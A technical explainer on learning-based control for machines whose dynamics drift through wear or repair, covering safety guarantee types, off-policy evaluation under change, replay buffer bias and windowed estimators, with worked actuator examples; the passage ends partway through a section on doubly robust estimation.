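# Learning control policies for physical systems whose dynamics drift, and how far their safety can be guaranteed

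## What is learned, what can drift, and what "safe" can mean

Learning-based control designs or improves a machine's controller using data on how the machine behaves. It combines machine learning with control theory, the engineering of systems that measure and correct their own behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the machine stays the same while the data accumulate, but in service bearings wear, technicians replace motors, and loads and weather change. A controller fitted to last month's data may then be wrong for this month's machine, and the proof that it was safe may no longer hold.

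### Feedback control as a learning problem

A feedback controller measures the state of a system, computes an action from the measurement, applies it and measures again. The state is the set of quantities that matter for what happens next, such as position, speed or temperature. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use "feedback controller" and "policy" as two names for one object, the rule that maps the measured state to an action. They write the system as

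x(next) = f(x, u, w),

where x is the state, u the action and w a random disturbance. The function f is the dynamics.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves its decisions by trial and error, uses a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe the same situation. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action (the transition probabilities), and a numerical reward for each step. The two descriptions are equivalent, as Schoellig and colleagues note, because f and the distribution of w together determine the transition probabilities. An episode is one run of limited length, such as a flight, a production batch, or a working day. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected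 return.

The transition probabilities of an MDP do not change over time. As *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) puts it, a decision in a given state "always results in the same (distribution of) consequence(s)". Applied to a motor, this assumes that it responds to a command after 10,000 hours exactly as it did on the first day. A non-stationary MDP drops this assumption and lets the probabilities differ from one episode to the next, but without some limit on the change, an engineer could learn nothing about the next episode from old data.

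Learning methods also differ in which policy produces their data. On-policy methods evaluate or improve a policy using episodes generated by that same policy, while off-policy methods use episodes generated by another, called the behaviour policy. Off-policy learning needs less new data because it can use each record for many updates. The records are usually kept in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that the algorithm samples each time it adjusts the policy. A buffer filled over a year contains records of the machine at every stage of that year's wear, but the standard algorithm treats them all as samples from one MDP.

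### An actuator that wears and is then repaired

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show the trouble:

x(next) = 1.2x + b·u + w.

Think of x as the tilt of a balancing machine away from upright and of u as the command to its motor. Without control the tilt grows by 20 per cent at each step. The number b is the actuator strength, the amount by which one unit of command moves the state. Let the policy be u = −k·x, so that the motor pushes against the tilt in proportion to its size. The gain k is the only thing to learn. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives

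x(next) = (1.2 − b·k)·x + w.

Without new disturbances, the tilt dies away if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1. This requires b·k to be between 0.2 and 2.2, so the stable gains run from 0.2/b to 2.2/b. A smaller gain pushes too weakly to stop the tilt from growing, and a larger one overshoots so far that each new tilt is larger than the last. At k = 1.2/b the factor is zero, so the policy cancels the current tilt in one step and only the latest disturbance remains.

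A new machine has b = 1. Its stable gains run from 0.2 to 2.2, and the cancelling gain is 1.2. If wear halves the actuator strength to b = 0.5, the stable range moves to 0.4 to 4.4 and the cancelling gain to 2.4. The old gain of 1.2 is still stable, but its factor is now 0.6 rather than 0. If the reward at each step is −x², and the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the old gain gives a long-run average x² of σ²/(1 − 0.6²), about 1.56σ². A gain of 2.4 reduces this to σ². An algorithm that maximises reward on the worn machine will therefore raise the gain from 1.2 towards 2.4, the best gain for that machine under this reward.

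Then a technician installs a new actuator and b returns to 1. The factor becomes 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. A tilt of 1 turns into −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and after ten steps it exceeds 6. The tilt grows as fast as it would with the motor off, but now it swings from side to side. Even a partial repair can make the system unstable, because a gain of 2.4 is too high once b passes 2.2/2.4, or about 0.92. Wear has to be much more severe to make the system unstable with the original gain of 1.2, since b would have to drop to one sixth.

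The gain was learned correctly, since it was the best one for the machine that produced the data. An improvement to the hardware then made it dangerous.

### Why learning continues on the real machine

The obvious precaution is to train the policy in a simulator and freeze it before installing it, and this often works. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained whole-body motor skills for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and collision-free navigation for a small Crazyflie drone, and moved both from simulation to hardware without retraining. They note that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of their safety theory. A common aid to such transfers is domain randomisation, which trains a single policy on many simulated machines with different masses, frictions and actuator strengths so that it copes with all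 of them.

Randomisation covers only the variation that designers include in the simulator. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a Mars rover, which will meet terrain and weather that its training did not include while its parts degrade. Randomisation also reduces performance within the range it covers. In the actuator example, no fixed gain cancels the state at both b = 0.5 and b = 1, so a policy trained on both must be suboptimal for at least one of them. Schoellig and colleagues observe that this loss is hard to characterise in advance. An operator whose machine runs for years may prefer to recover the lost performance by learning from the machine's current behaviour.

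That choice has its own risks, because a learning algorithm finds better actions partly by trying worse ones. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a simulated cart learns to swing up a pole and balance it, and with a set probability it takes a random action instead of following its current policy. Its performance is erratic during training and sometimes gets worse. A bad trial on hardware, unlike one in a simulator, can break the machine, so Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, call for safety during learning as well as for the finished policy. When the dynamics drift, there may never be a finished policy, and Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, extends the requirement to the machine's whole working life, including every period of readjustment after a change. According to his survey,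 most existing safe methods still assume that nothing changes.

### Kinds of drift

Drift can be gradual or sudden, and it can recur. A motor's friction rises and a battery's capacity falls slightly with each use, and Chandak and colleagues expect a controller's quality to change smoothly as this happens. They give physical damage and a sensor upgrade as examples of sudden change, and the repaired actuator is another. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), a paper on replay buffers, models sudden changes as a sequence of transition laws, each of which holds until a switching time, when the next replaces it. Conditions recur when the seasons repeat, and may also recur for the Mars rover if it returns to ground it has crossed before. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) represents gradual, recurring drift with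 a hidden parameter in the transition probabilities, which may, for example, follow a noisy sine wave and so return to earlier values.

How useful old records are depends on the pace of drift. Under slow wear, the most recent records are nearly right. After a sudden break, none of the earlier records describes the changed part of the machine. When drift recurs, stale records can become accurate again, so deleting them can lose useful data. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, make this point about systems that adapt by reading a record of past interactions while their parameters stay fixed, but it applies equally to a replay buffer.

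Drift also differs in whether it changes a system's dynamics or only its operating statistics, meaning the distribution of loads, set points, disturbances and starting states that it meets. A worn motor changes the dynamics, because the same command in the same state now has a different effect. A delivery drone that moves to a new district may fly longer routes and start from other places, but if its airframe responds to every command as before, only its operating statistics have changed. In machine learning terms, which Tomashevskiy applies to control, a change in the inputs alone is covariate shift, and a change in how outputs depend on inputs is concept drift. A model of the drone's dynamics is still valid after the move, though it may be inaccurate in states that the old routes seldom reached.

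Whether a change counts as a change in the dynamics or in the disturbance can depend on the notation. A gustier season changes only the distribution of w and leaves f the same. An MDP, however, folds w into its transition probabilities, so the same season changes the transition law. An engineer who tests for changed dynamics by monitoring transition probabilities will therefore also detect changes in the weather, even when f is the same.

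*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive drift, such as corrosion, which has outside causes, from active drift, such as wear from hard driving, which the controller causes by using the machine. A motor usually undergoes both, which the paper calls hybrid drift. In its example, a robot does one task a day, either walking for a reward of 8 or running for a reward of 10. Running wears the motors and lowers all later rewards for both tasks by a small fraction.

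Suppose the fraction is 2 per cent. On any given day running still yields more reward than walking, so a method that treats the decline as externally caused will choose running every day. After 25 days the robot that always ran has collected a total reward of about 198, compared with 200 for the robot that always walked, and the gap then widens. Tracking the drift perfectly would not help the running robot, because its own policy causes the drift.

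A change can also leave no trace in the data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, a 2026 paper on hidden changes in dynamics, concerns components that can fail without changing the statistics of the machine's behaviour under its current policy. For example, a reserve brake that the policy never applies can seize up without affecting the data. The fault appears only when someone deliberately applies the brake or a new policy starts to rely on it.

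### Four claims that go by the name of safety

Engineers who call a learned policy safe may mean different things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common forms of safety constraint in reinforcement learning alone. Four claims cover most of what matters for a machine whose dynamics drift. In the table, a cost is a number that measures harm or the breach of a limit, just as a reward measures success.

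| Claim | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than a baseline policy, with a stated probability | P(expected return of new policy ≥ expected return of baseline) ≥ 1 − α | Any harm that the baseline also does; a worse policy with probability up to α |
| Expected cost under a limit | E[total cost of an episode] ≤ d | Single episodes with costs far above d |
| Low probability of violation at every step | P(limit respected at step t) ≥ p, for every t | Violations that add up over a long run |
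| No violation for any disturbance within bounds | Limit respected at every step, for every w in a given set W | Anything, once a disturbance or an error in the model falls outside W |

Claims lower in the table are stronger in that they usually require more of the policy and more knowledge from the engineer. But a policy can satisfy a stronger claim without satisfying every weaker one. For example, a controller that never breaks a limit can still earn less reward than the baseline.

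A guarantee that a new policy is no worse than a baseline suits plants that already have an accepted controller. Chandak and colleagues state this guarantee for a future episode, and the user picks α, the largest acceptable probability of installing a worse policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) gives a similar guarantee, up to a stated margin, by making the new policy copy the baseline's probability of taking an action in any state where the data hold few examples of that action. Neither guarantee covers physical damage unless the reward accounts for it.

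The most common setting for training safe policies is the constrained MDP, which adds a limit on expected cost to an MDP. The limit applies only to the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates this weakness with a toy problem in which the action "left" earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while "right" ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage 5. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average is still 5, but damage follows a geometric distribution, exceeding 5 in about one episode in three and reaching 10 or more in about one in six. A limit on expected damage may be acceptable for a warehouse operator who can tolerate some scuffed pallets, but it is a poor description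 of safety for a machine that one bad episode can destroy.

A safety constraint can limit the probability of a violation at each step. Brunke and colleagues place this kind of constraint in the middle of their three safety levels, above penalties and expected-cost limits and below hard constraints. Its protection over a whole run weakens as the run gets longer. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and violations occur independently, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. A joint chance constraint is stricter because it limits the probability of any violation in the whole episode. Wachi and colleagues connect it with expected cost through an inequality: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 0.01 too. However, a low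 probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that gets stuck in an unsafe state for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 has an expected count of 1, although 99 per cent of its episodes have no violations. Mestres and colleagues also stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, even though a suitable choice of cost lets one imply the other.

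The claim of no violation at all comes from control theory and usually relies on an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. Satisfying a limit now is not enough, since a fast car one metre from a wall has not hit it but can no longer stop in time. For the worn actuator, with b = 0.5 and k = 2.4, the next state equals the disturbance w, so if w always stays between −1 and 1, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant set for x.

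After the repair the disturbances are no larger than before, yet from x = 1 the next state can be as low as −2.2, because the bound covered w but not changes in b. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual remedy of counting model errors as part of the disturbance. Here the repair adds −1.2x to w, and that term grows with the state, which is supposed to stay small. An engineer who had allowed from the start for any b between 0.5 and 1 would have had to reject the gain of 2.4, which gives the best performance on the worn machine.

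## Why guarantees drawn from past data fail after a change

A repair can undermine a statistical guarantee just as it undermined the bound on disturbances. Before an engineer installs a new policy, the only evidence of how well it will perform is often a record of the machine running under another policy. Off-policy evaluation uses that record to estimate the new policy's expected return. It corrects for the difference between the two policies but assumes that the machine has stayed the same.

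### Reweighting old trajectories

The basic method is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, applies this to whole trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode.

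Let β(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same for the new policy. Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that the recorded machine then moves to state s′, and d(s) the probability that an episode starts in s. The probability of a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1, s2 and so on under the behaviour policy is

d(s0) × β(a0|s0) × P(s1|s0, a0) × β(a1|s1) × P(s2|s1, a1) × …

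Under the new policy, π takes the place of β and nothing else changes. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels d and every P, which leaves

weight = [π(a0|s0) / β(a0|s0)] × [π(a1|s1) / β(a1|s1)] × …

The engineer knows both policies, so computing the weight requires no model of the machine. If the behaviour policy braked hard in some state with probability 0.2 and the new policy would do so with probability 0.6, that step contributes a factor of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return on the machine as it behaved when the data were recorded. A common refinement, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it.

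The method works only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes the actions that the new policy would take. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that the behaviour policy gives every action at least a minimum probability. A controller that always applies u = −k·x does not meet this condition, so the operator has to add random variation to the commands while recording data.

Now suppose that the machine changes after the recording and its transition probabilities become P′. The transition terms no longer cancel, and the correct weight has a second part:

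[P′(s1|s0, a0) / P(s1|s0, a0)] × [P′(s2|s1, a1) / P(s2|s1, a1)] × …

Standard off-policy evaluation leaves this factor out. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) derives it for robot policies that move from a simulator to hardware. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to reweight trajectories from a simulator that differs from the system of interest.

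For the actuator, the missing factor has a simple form. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the actuator strength changes from b to b′, each step contributes

exp(Δ·u·w − ½·Δ²·u²), with Δ = b′ − b.

If a repair raises the strength from 0.5 to 1 and the recorded command is u = 2, a step with disturbance w = 1 gets a factor of 1.65, and a step with w = −1 gets 0.22. The calculation requires b′, the strength after the repair, which an engineer evaluating a policy before the repair does not know. The engineer may not even know that a repair is coming.

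Katdare and colleagues estimate the ratio from data, which requires transitions from both systems. Their bound on the error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound on the error in predicted performance grows exponentially with episode length, and in practice they keep episodes to about 100 steps. An operator cannot collect transitions from a machine until it exists, and then only by running it under a policy whose quality on that machine is still unknown.

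Methods that weight single transitions instead of whole trajectories rely on the same cancellation. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) corrects a learned dynamics model's uncertainty estimates for a change of policy. It weights each transition by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied by the ratio of how often they visit the state. The transition law drops out because the paper assumes that both policies act on the same system.

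### More data around the wrong value

A confidence interval describes only the random error from having a limited number of episodes. A change in the machine adds an error that shifts every old record in the same direction, so averaging more old records does not reduce it.

Suppose a policy would have earned an average return of 100 on the recorded machine and will earn 90 on the current one, and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 50. With 25 recorded episodes, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 20 either side of the sample average and contains the current value of 90 about 83 per cent of the time. With 400 episodes, it extends only about 5 either side and contains 90 about 2 per cent of the time. The additional data improve the estimate for the recorded machine, but they also narrow the interval around that machine's average, which makes it almost worthless as a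 guarantee for the current machine.

Using only recent data reduces this error but may not make the interval valid. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) studied simulated recommendation systems whose rewards changed between periods. They report that even a short window of past periods can bias the estimate enough that the interval covers the true value less often than it should.

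Slow drift can be more dangerous than fast drift. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, a safety test that assumed a fixed system approved policies worse than the existing one more often when drift was slow. Fast drift made the measured returns vary so much that the test's confidence intervals were wide, so it usually kept the existing policy.

Learned dynamics models have a related problem. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input, and engineers often use that uncertainty to decide where a controller may safely take the machine. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, point out that the uncertainty can be small while the prediction is far off, because the variance reflects only statistical uncertainty about a function that stays fixed. The formula for the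 variance uses the recorded states and actions but not the next states that the machine reached. If one record shows the tilt falling after a command and another shows it rising after the same command, the variance shrinks just as much as if the tilt had fallen both times.

### Two gains that trade places

Such an error does the most harm when it changes which policy looks better. In the actuator example, with disturbances of variance 1, the choice might be between the original gain of k = 1.2 and a gain of k = 2.1. As before, the long-run average of x² is 1/(1 − c²), where c = 1.2 − b·k.

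| Gain k | Average x² on the worn machine, b = 0.5 | Average x² on the repaired machine, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 1.02 | 5.26 |

On the worn machine, the higher gain reduces the average squared tilt by about a third. A test against the baseline gain of 1.2 will therefore approve the higher gain at any confidence level the engineer chooses, given enough records of that machine. After the repair, the higher gain is more than five times worse than the baseline. The two gains perform equally well at b of about 0.73, so the higher gain is still better after a partial repair that stops short of that value.

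A gain of 2.1 is still inside the stable range for b = 1, which ends at 2.2, so the machine does not fall over, but it swings more widely. If the tilt must stay between −3 and 3 and the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the machine exceeds these limits in about 0.3 per cent of steps before the repair and about 19 per cent after it.

### A replay buffer with two machines in it

In the discussion so far, all the data came from the machine before its repair. If the algorithm keeps learning after the repair, its replay buffer will hold data from both before and after, and a model fitted to the whole buffer won't accurately describe the machine in either condition.

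Take a more severely worn actuator, with b = 0.2, for which the cancelling gain is 1.2/0.2 = 6. A technician replaces it with a new one, and b becomes 1. Some time later, seven-eighths of the buffer still comes from the worn actuator. The algorithm estimates b by least squares:

estimate of b = sum of u·(x(next) − 1.2x) / sum of u².

This is an average of the two actuator strengths, weighted by u², the energy of each record's command. If commands before and after the repair have the same average energy, the estimate settles near 7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.3, which matches neither the worn actuator nor the repaired one. The algorithm computes a gain of 4, which would cancel the tilt at b = 0.3, and applies it to a machine with b = 1. The factor becomes 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the tilt changes sign and nearly triples in size at every step. The same gain would have been stable on the worn actuator,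 where the factor is 0.4.

If the old and new commands have equal energy, the loop becomes stable only when records from the worn actuator make up less than about 57 per cent of the buffer. A buffer with 7,000 old records therefore needs more than 5,300 new ones. Driving the repaired machine gently while these accumulate makes the estimate worse. Commands half as large have a quarter of the energy, and at the same seven-to-one ratio they lower the estimate to about 0.23. Violent swings produce large commands that correct the estimate quickly, but they may destroy the machine first.

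*Learning Dynamical Systems by Leveraging Data from Similar Systems* (2023) studies a pooled estimate like this one, combining data from a system and a similar auxiliary system, with an adjustable weight on the auxiliary data. An ordinary replay buffer in effect gives the old machine's records full weight.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the resulting error into its parts. Let m be the weight of the old data, D the difference between the old and the current value, and σ² the noise in each observation. Then

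mean squared error = m²·D² + m²·σ²/n(old) + (1 − m)²·σ²/n(new).

The second and third terms shrink as records accumulate, but the first stays the same as long as the proportions do. In the example, m·D is 7/8 × 0.8 = 0.7, which equals the gap between the estimate of 0.3 and the true strength of 1. Old data can be worth keeping after a small change, because when D is small, discarding them removes little bias and leaves fewer observations to average out the noise.

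Yang and colleagues then tested the effect on a simulated two-legged walker trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the dynamics from the replay buffer and trains a policy on that model. After the actuator gain dropped permanently to half, the average return was 177 with the full buffer and 323 with only the latest 10,000 transitions. The smaller buffer alone does not explain the difference, because in a second set of runs, a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history gave a return of 128, compared with 220 for the full buffer and 288 for the latest 10,000.

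The advantage of recent data depended on how large the change was and whether it lasted. When the gain fell only to 0.6 of its original value, discarding old records lowered the return by 154. When the gain alternated between full and half strength, training on the full buffer gave a return of 481, compared with 290 for the recent window, because each switch made some of the old records accurate again. These results come from five simulated runs per condition. Discarding old records barely helped a second algorithm, TD-MPC2, after an actuator failed.

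### Value functions learned from mixed records

Some algorithms learn a value function without fitting a model of the dynamics. The value function gives the expected return from each state, or from each action in each state. These algorithms have the same problem, because the next state in each record reflects how the machine behaved before the change.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each record it moves Q(s, a) towards

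r + γ × (largest Q in the next state),

where r is the recorded reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy that chose the action does not appear in this rule. Q-learning therefore needs no importance weights for records from older policies, as *GB-DQN* (2025) notes, though the same paper adds that its buffer mixes records from before and after a drift. The updates for a given state and action average over the next states in all those records. If a share m of them comes from the old machine, the algorithm learns values for a machine whose transition probabilities are m·P(old) + (1 − m)·P(new).

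Formal results support this account in simple cases. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) describes how a value function trained on a finite batch of data converges to the value under the transition probabilities most likely to have produced that batch. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) similarly proves that Q-learning on a continuous state space divided into bins converges to a limit that is optimal for a model averaged over the data. Neural networks add their own errors but fit the same averaged targets.

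The value under the averaged transition probabilities can be far from the average of the two machines' values. For example, suppose a manoeuvre has ten steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step succeeds half the time on the worn machine and always on the repaired one. With equal numbers of records from both, the learned probability of success is 0.75 per step, or about 6 per cent for the whole manoeuvre. However, the repaired machine completes the manoeuvre every time, so the average over the two machines is about 50 per cent. The learned figure is too low because the averaged model picks one of the two machines at random for each step, when in fact the same machine performs all ten.

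If the machine had been damaged instead of repaired, the true figure would be 0.1 per cent, and the same 6 per cent would be far too optimistic.

*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) analyses a related case, in which several learners in different environments average their Q-functions. The learners behave as if they had trained in an "imaginary environment". Values in that environment approximate the average over the real environments only if the real environments are not too different from each other.

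The way the algorithm picks records can make the fault worse. Many replay methods favor records whose outcomes differ most from the current value estimates. As the estimates begin to fit the new machine, the old records can become the ones with the largest errors, so the algorithm replays them more often. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* states that outdated experience undermines sample selection in this way.

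### The same machine under heavier loads

A guarantee can also fail while the dynamics stay exactly the same. Suppose that a crane breaks a safety limit in 0.1 per cent of runs with a light load and 5 per cent of runs with a heavy one. In the past year 2 per cent of its runs were heavy, so the overall rate was

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

The next year a new customer raises the share of heavy loads to 30 per cent. The rate becomes

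0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5% ≈ 1.6%.

The crane now breaks the limit eight times as often, although it responds to every command as before. A certificate that put the rate below 0.5 per cent no longer holds because the mix of loads has changed since last year.

This failure is easier to repair than one caused by changed dynamics. The rates for each type of load still hold, so an engineer who records the loads can recompute the overall rate from the new mix. Importance sampling makes the same correction by giving each heavy run a weight of 0.30/0.02 = 15 and each light run a weight of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The operator can find the new mix by counting loads as they arrive, but reweighting for changed dynamics requires comparing probabilities for every state and action.

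The correction still needs enough records of the conditions that have become common. In 10,000 runs from the first year, about 200 had heavy loads, and about 10 of those broke the limit. An exact 95 per cent interval for the heavy-load rate runs from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, which gives a range of 0.8 to 2.8 per cent for the new overall rate. The correction does not work for loads heavier than any in the records, because there are no such runs to reweight.

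The load also has to be part of the measured state. Otherwise, light and heavy runs appear in the data as different outcomes of the same action, and a change in the mix of loads looks like a change in the dynamics. Chandak and colleagues let transition probabilities and rewards vary between episodes but hold the distribution of starting states fixed, so their guarantee does not cover shifts in the starting conditions.

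### How far a small change can move performance

If the dynamics change only slightly between episodes, one might hope that a policy's performance also changes slightly, so that an old estimate remains usable with a small allowance for error. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound of this form. Let ε(P) be the most that the transition probabilities for any state and action can change between consecutive episodes, adding up the absolute changes over all next states. Let ε(R) be the most that any expected reward can change, and let every reward lie between −R and R. Over n episodes, the expected return of a fixed policy changes by at most

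n × [γ·R·ε(P)/(1 − γ)² + ε(R)/(1 − γ)].

Such a bound is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in one quantity to a constant times the change in another, here the number of episodes.

Even slow drift can quickly make the bound uninformative. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and stay unchanged, and ε(P) is 0.001. This value of ε(P) corresponds to a different outcome in one transition out of 2,000, since the sum counts both the probability that one next state loses and the probability that another gains. The bound then allows the expected return to change by 0.99 × 0.001/0.01² = 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, a range of 200, so after about 20 episodes the bound allows any possible change.

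The denominator is squared because the proof divides by 1 − γ twice. First, a changed transition can send the machine into a different state, and the rest of the run may then differ. This multiplies the effect by γ/(1 − γ), or 99, so the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state can differ by 0.099 in total. Second, the return adds up rewards over an effective length of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, and 100 × 0.099 gives 9.9.

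Chandak and colleagues call their bound tight and give an example in which it holds with equality. But the example sets the discount factor to zero, which removes the transition term, so it shows only that the reward term is tight. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the best possible bound on the difference in a policy's value between two systems. They observe that the usual argument adds the same amount of divergence between the systems at every step, so the probability on which they differ eventually adds up to more than 1. Their formula instead tracks how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Converted to rewards between −1 and 1, it gives about 9.4 after one episode, close to the linear bound. It reaches 99.5, half of the range, after 20 episodes and 90 per cent of the range after about 180.

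The sharper bound delays the problem but does not remove it, and a plausible example attains the bound. In this example, a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and −1 at every step after it breaks down. At first it never breaks down, and its return is 100. Twenty episodes later it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, and its expected return has fallen to 0.5.

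Many machines are far less sensitive. For the actuator with normally distributed disturbances and a command of 2, a fall of only 0.06 per cent in the actuator strength, b, changes the transition probabilities by 0.001. Twenty such falls reduce b from 1 to about 0.987, and with a gain of 1.2 the average squared tilt then rises by about 0.02 per cent. Feedback corrects each small error before it can grow, but a general bound must also hold for machines on which a single error is permanent. To get a useful guarantee, an engineer has to assume something beyond the transition probabilities changing only slightly. Chandak and colleagues therefore drop this condition and assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which their method forecasts.

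### Why arbitrary change rules out guarantees

Chandak and colleagues note that if the machine can change without limit, any policy's performance in a future episode could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best, regardless of the data already collected.

Suppose an algorithm uses the records of all episodes so far to return a policy that is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to be no worse than the baseline. There are two possible futures. In the first, the machine stays the same, and some new policy would be an improvement. In the second, the machine changes after the last recorded episode, so that any departure from the baseline's actions causes a breakdown. The records are the same in both cases, so the algorithm returns the baseline with the same probability in both. For the guarantee to hold in the second, that probability must be at least 1 − α. An algorithm whose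 guarantee holds under every possible change can therefore improve on the baseline with probability at most α, even if the machine stays the same.

Guarantees that do not refer to a baseline are more fragile, because even keeping the old controller may violate them. If the technician who replaces the actuator connects the motor backwards, b becomes −1 and the stable gains, which ran from 0.2 to 2.2, now run from −2.2 to −0.2. No fixed gain stabilises both versions of the machine, and data from before the repair cannot be used to tell which version the controller will face. Guarantees of limited expected cost, of a low probability of violation and of no violation would all fail here.

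Every workable method therefore rules out some futures in advance. Liu and colleagues assume that conditions hold steady within known periods. Iten and colleagues assume a limit on the total change in the dynamics. Robust control usually requires a range for each uncertain quantity, such as b between 0.5 and 1. Using a controller that measures the change as it happens also requires assuming that the machine will stay safe long enough for the measurements to arrive.

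Past data can contradict an assumption about how the dynamics will change but cannot establish it, because the same records are compatible with a future in which the assumption fails. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how fast a bearing can wear, or a maintenance rule that forbids replacing a motor without telling the people responsible for the controller.

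## Testing a new policy on data from an older system

Published methods for testing a new policy on old records mostly still use importance sampling, but they differ in what they assume about the drift. The simplest assumption is that performance changes slowly, so recent episodes give nearly correct estimates of current performance.

### Giving recent episodes more weight

A sliding window averages the weighted returns of only the latest τ episodes. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, analysed it for recommendation systems, where each episode is a single decision, such as which song to suggest. They assume that a policy's expected reward changes by at most an amount L from one episode to the next. This limits performance directly, whereas the Lipschitz bound discussed earlier started from the transition probabilities. The window then has

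bias ≤ L·(τ − 1)/2 and variance = v/τ,

where v is the variance of one weighted return. The bias bound is L times the average age of the episodes in the window. Without a window, the average age keeps growing for as long as the machine runs, and the bound grows with it.

Suppose that wear lowers a policy's expected return by 0.05 per episode and that the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 50. An average over the latest 1,000 episodes overestimates the current expected return by about 25, with a standard error of 1.6. An average over the latest ten overestimates it by about 0.2, but with a standard error of 16. A window of about 126 episodes minimizes the mean squared error, with a bias of 3.1 and a standard error of 4.5.

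That window is too long for a safety test. The usual 95 per cent interval around its estimate contains the current value only 89 per cent of the time. A one-sided test does worse, because the 95 per cent lower bound lies above the true return in 17 per cent of cases instead of 5. Under a steady decline, these percentages hold for almost any rate of wear and amount of noise, since the window with the smallest squared error always leaves a bias of about 0.7 standard errors. A window of 32 episodes reduces the lower bound's error rate from 17 per cent to 6, but it doubles the width of the interval, and the engineer has to know L to choose it. Some of the failed intervals that Liu and colleagues reported came from windows that reached back only one 60-day period.

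Exponential weighting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Each new episode multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by λ, which is below 1. In the long run the bias is at most L·λ/(1 − λ) and the variance is v·(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). If λ = (τ − 1)/(τ + 1), both expressions equal those for a window of τ episodes, so neither method has an advantage under steady drift. After a sudden change, a window of 126 episodes contains no old records once 126 new ones have arrived, while the matching exponential average, with λ of about 0.984, still gives the old ones 13.5 per cent of the weight.

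Jagerman and colleagues tested both estimators on recommendation data from the music service LastFM and the bookmarking service Delicious. The estimators were much more accurate than an unweighted average under both abrupt and smooth changes.

### Old data for the prediction, new data for the correction

A maintenance log often records when a machine changed. In that case old data can help without biasing the result, provided that they supply only a prediction and data from after the change correct it. The doubly robust estimator works this way. Let V(s0) be a prediction, learned from old records, of the new policy's return from starting state s0. With n episodes recorded since the change,

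estimate = average of V(s0) over starting states + (1/n) × sum of w·[G − V(s0)],

where G is the return of a new episode and w its importance weight.

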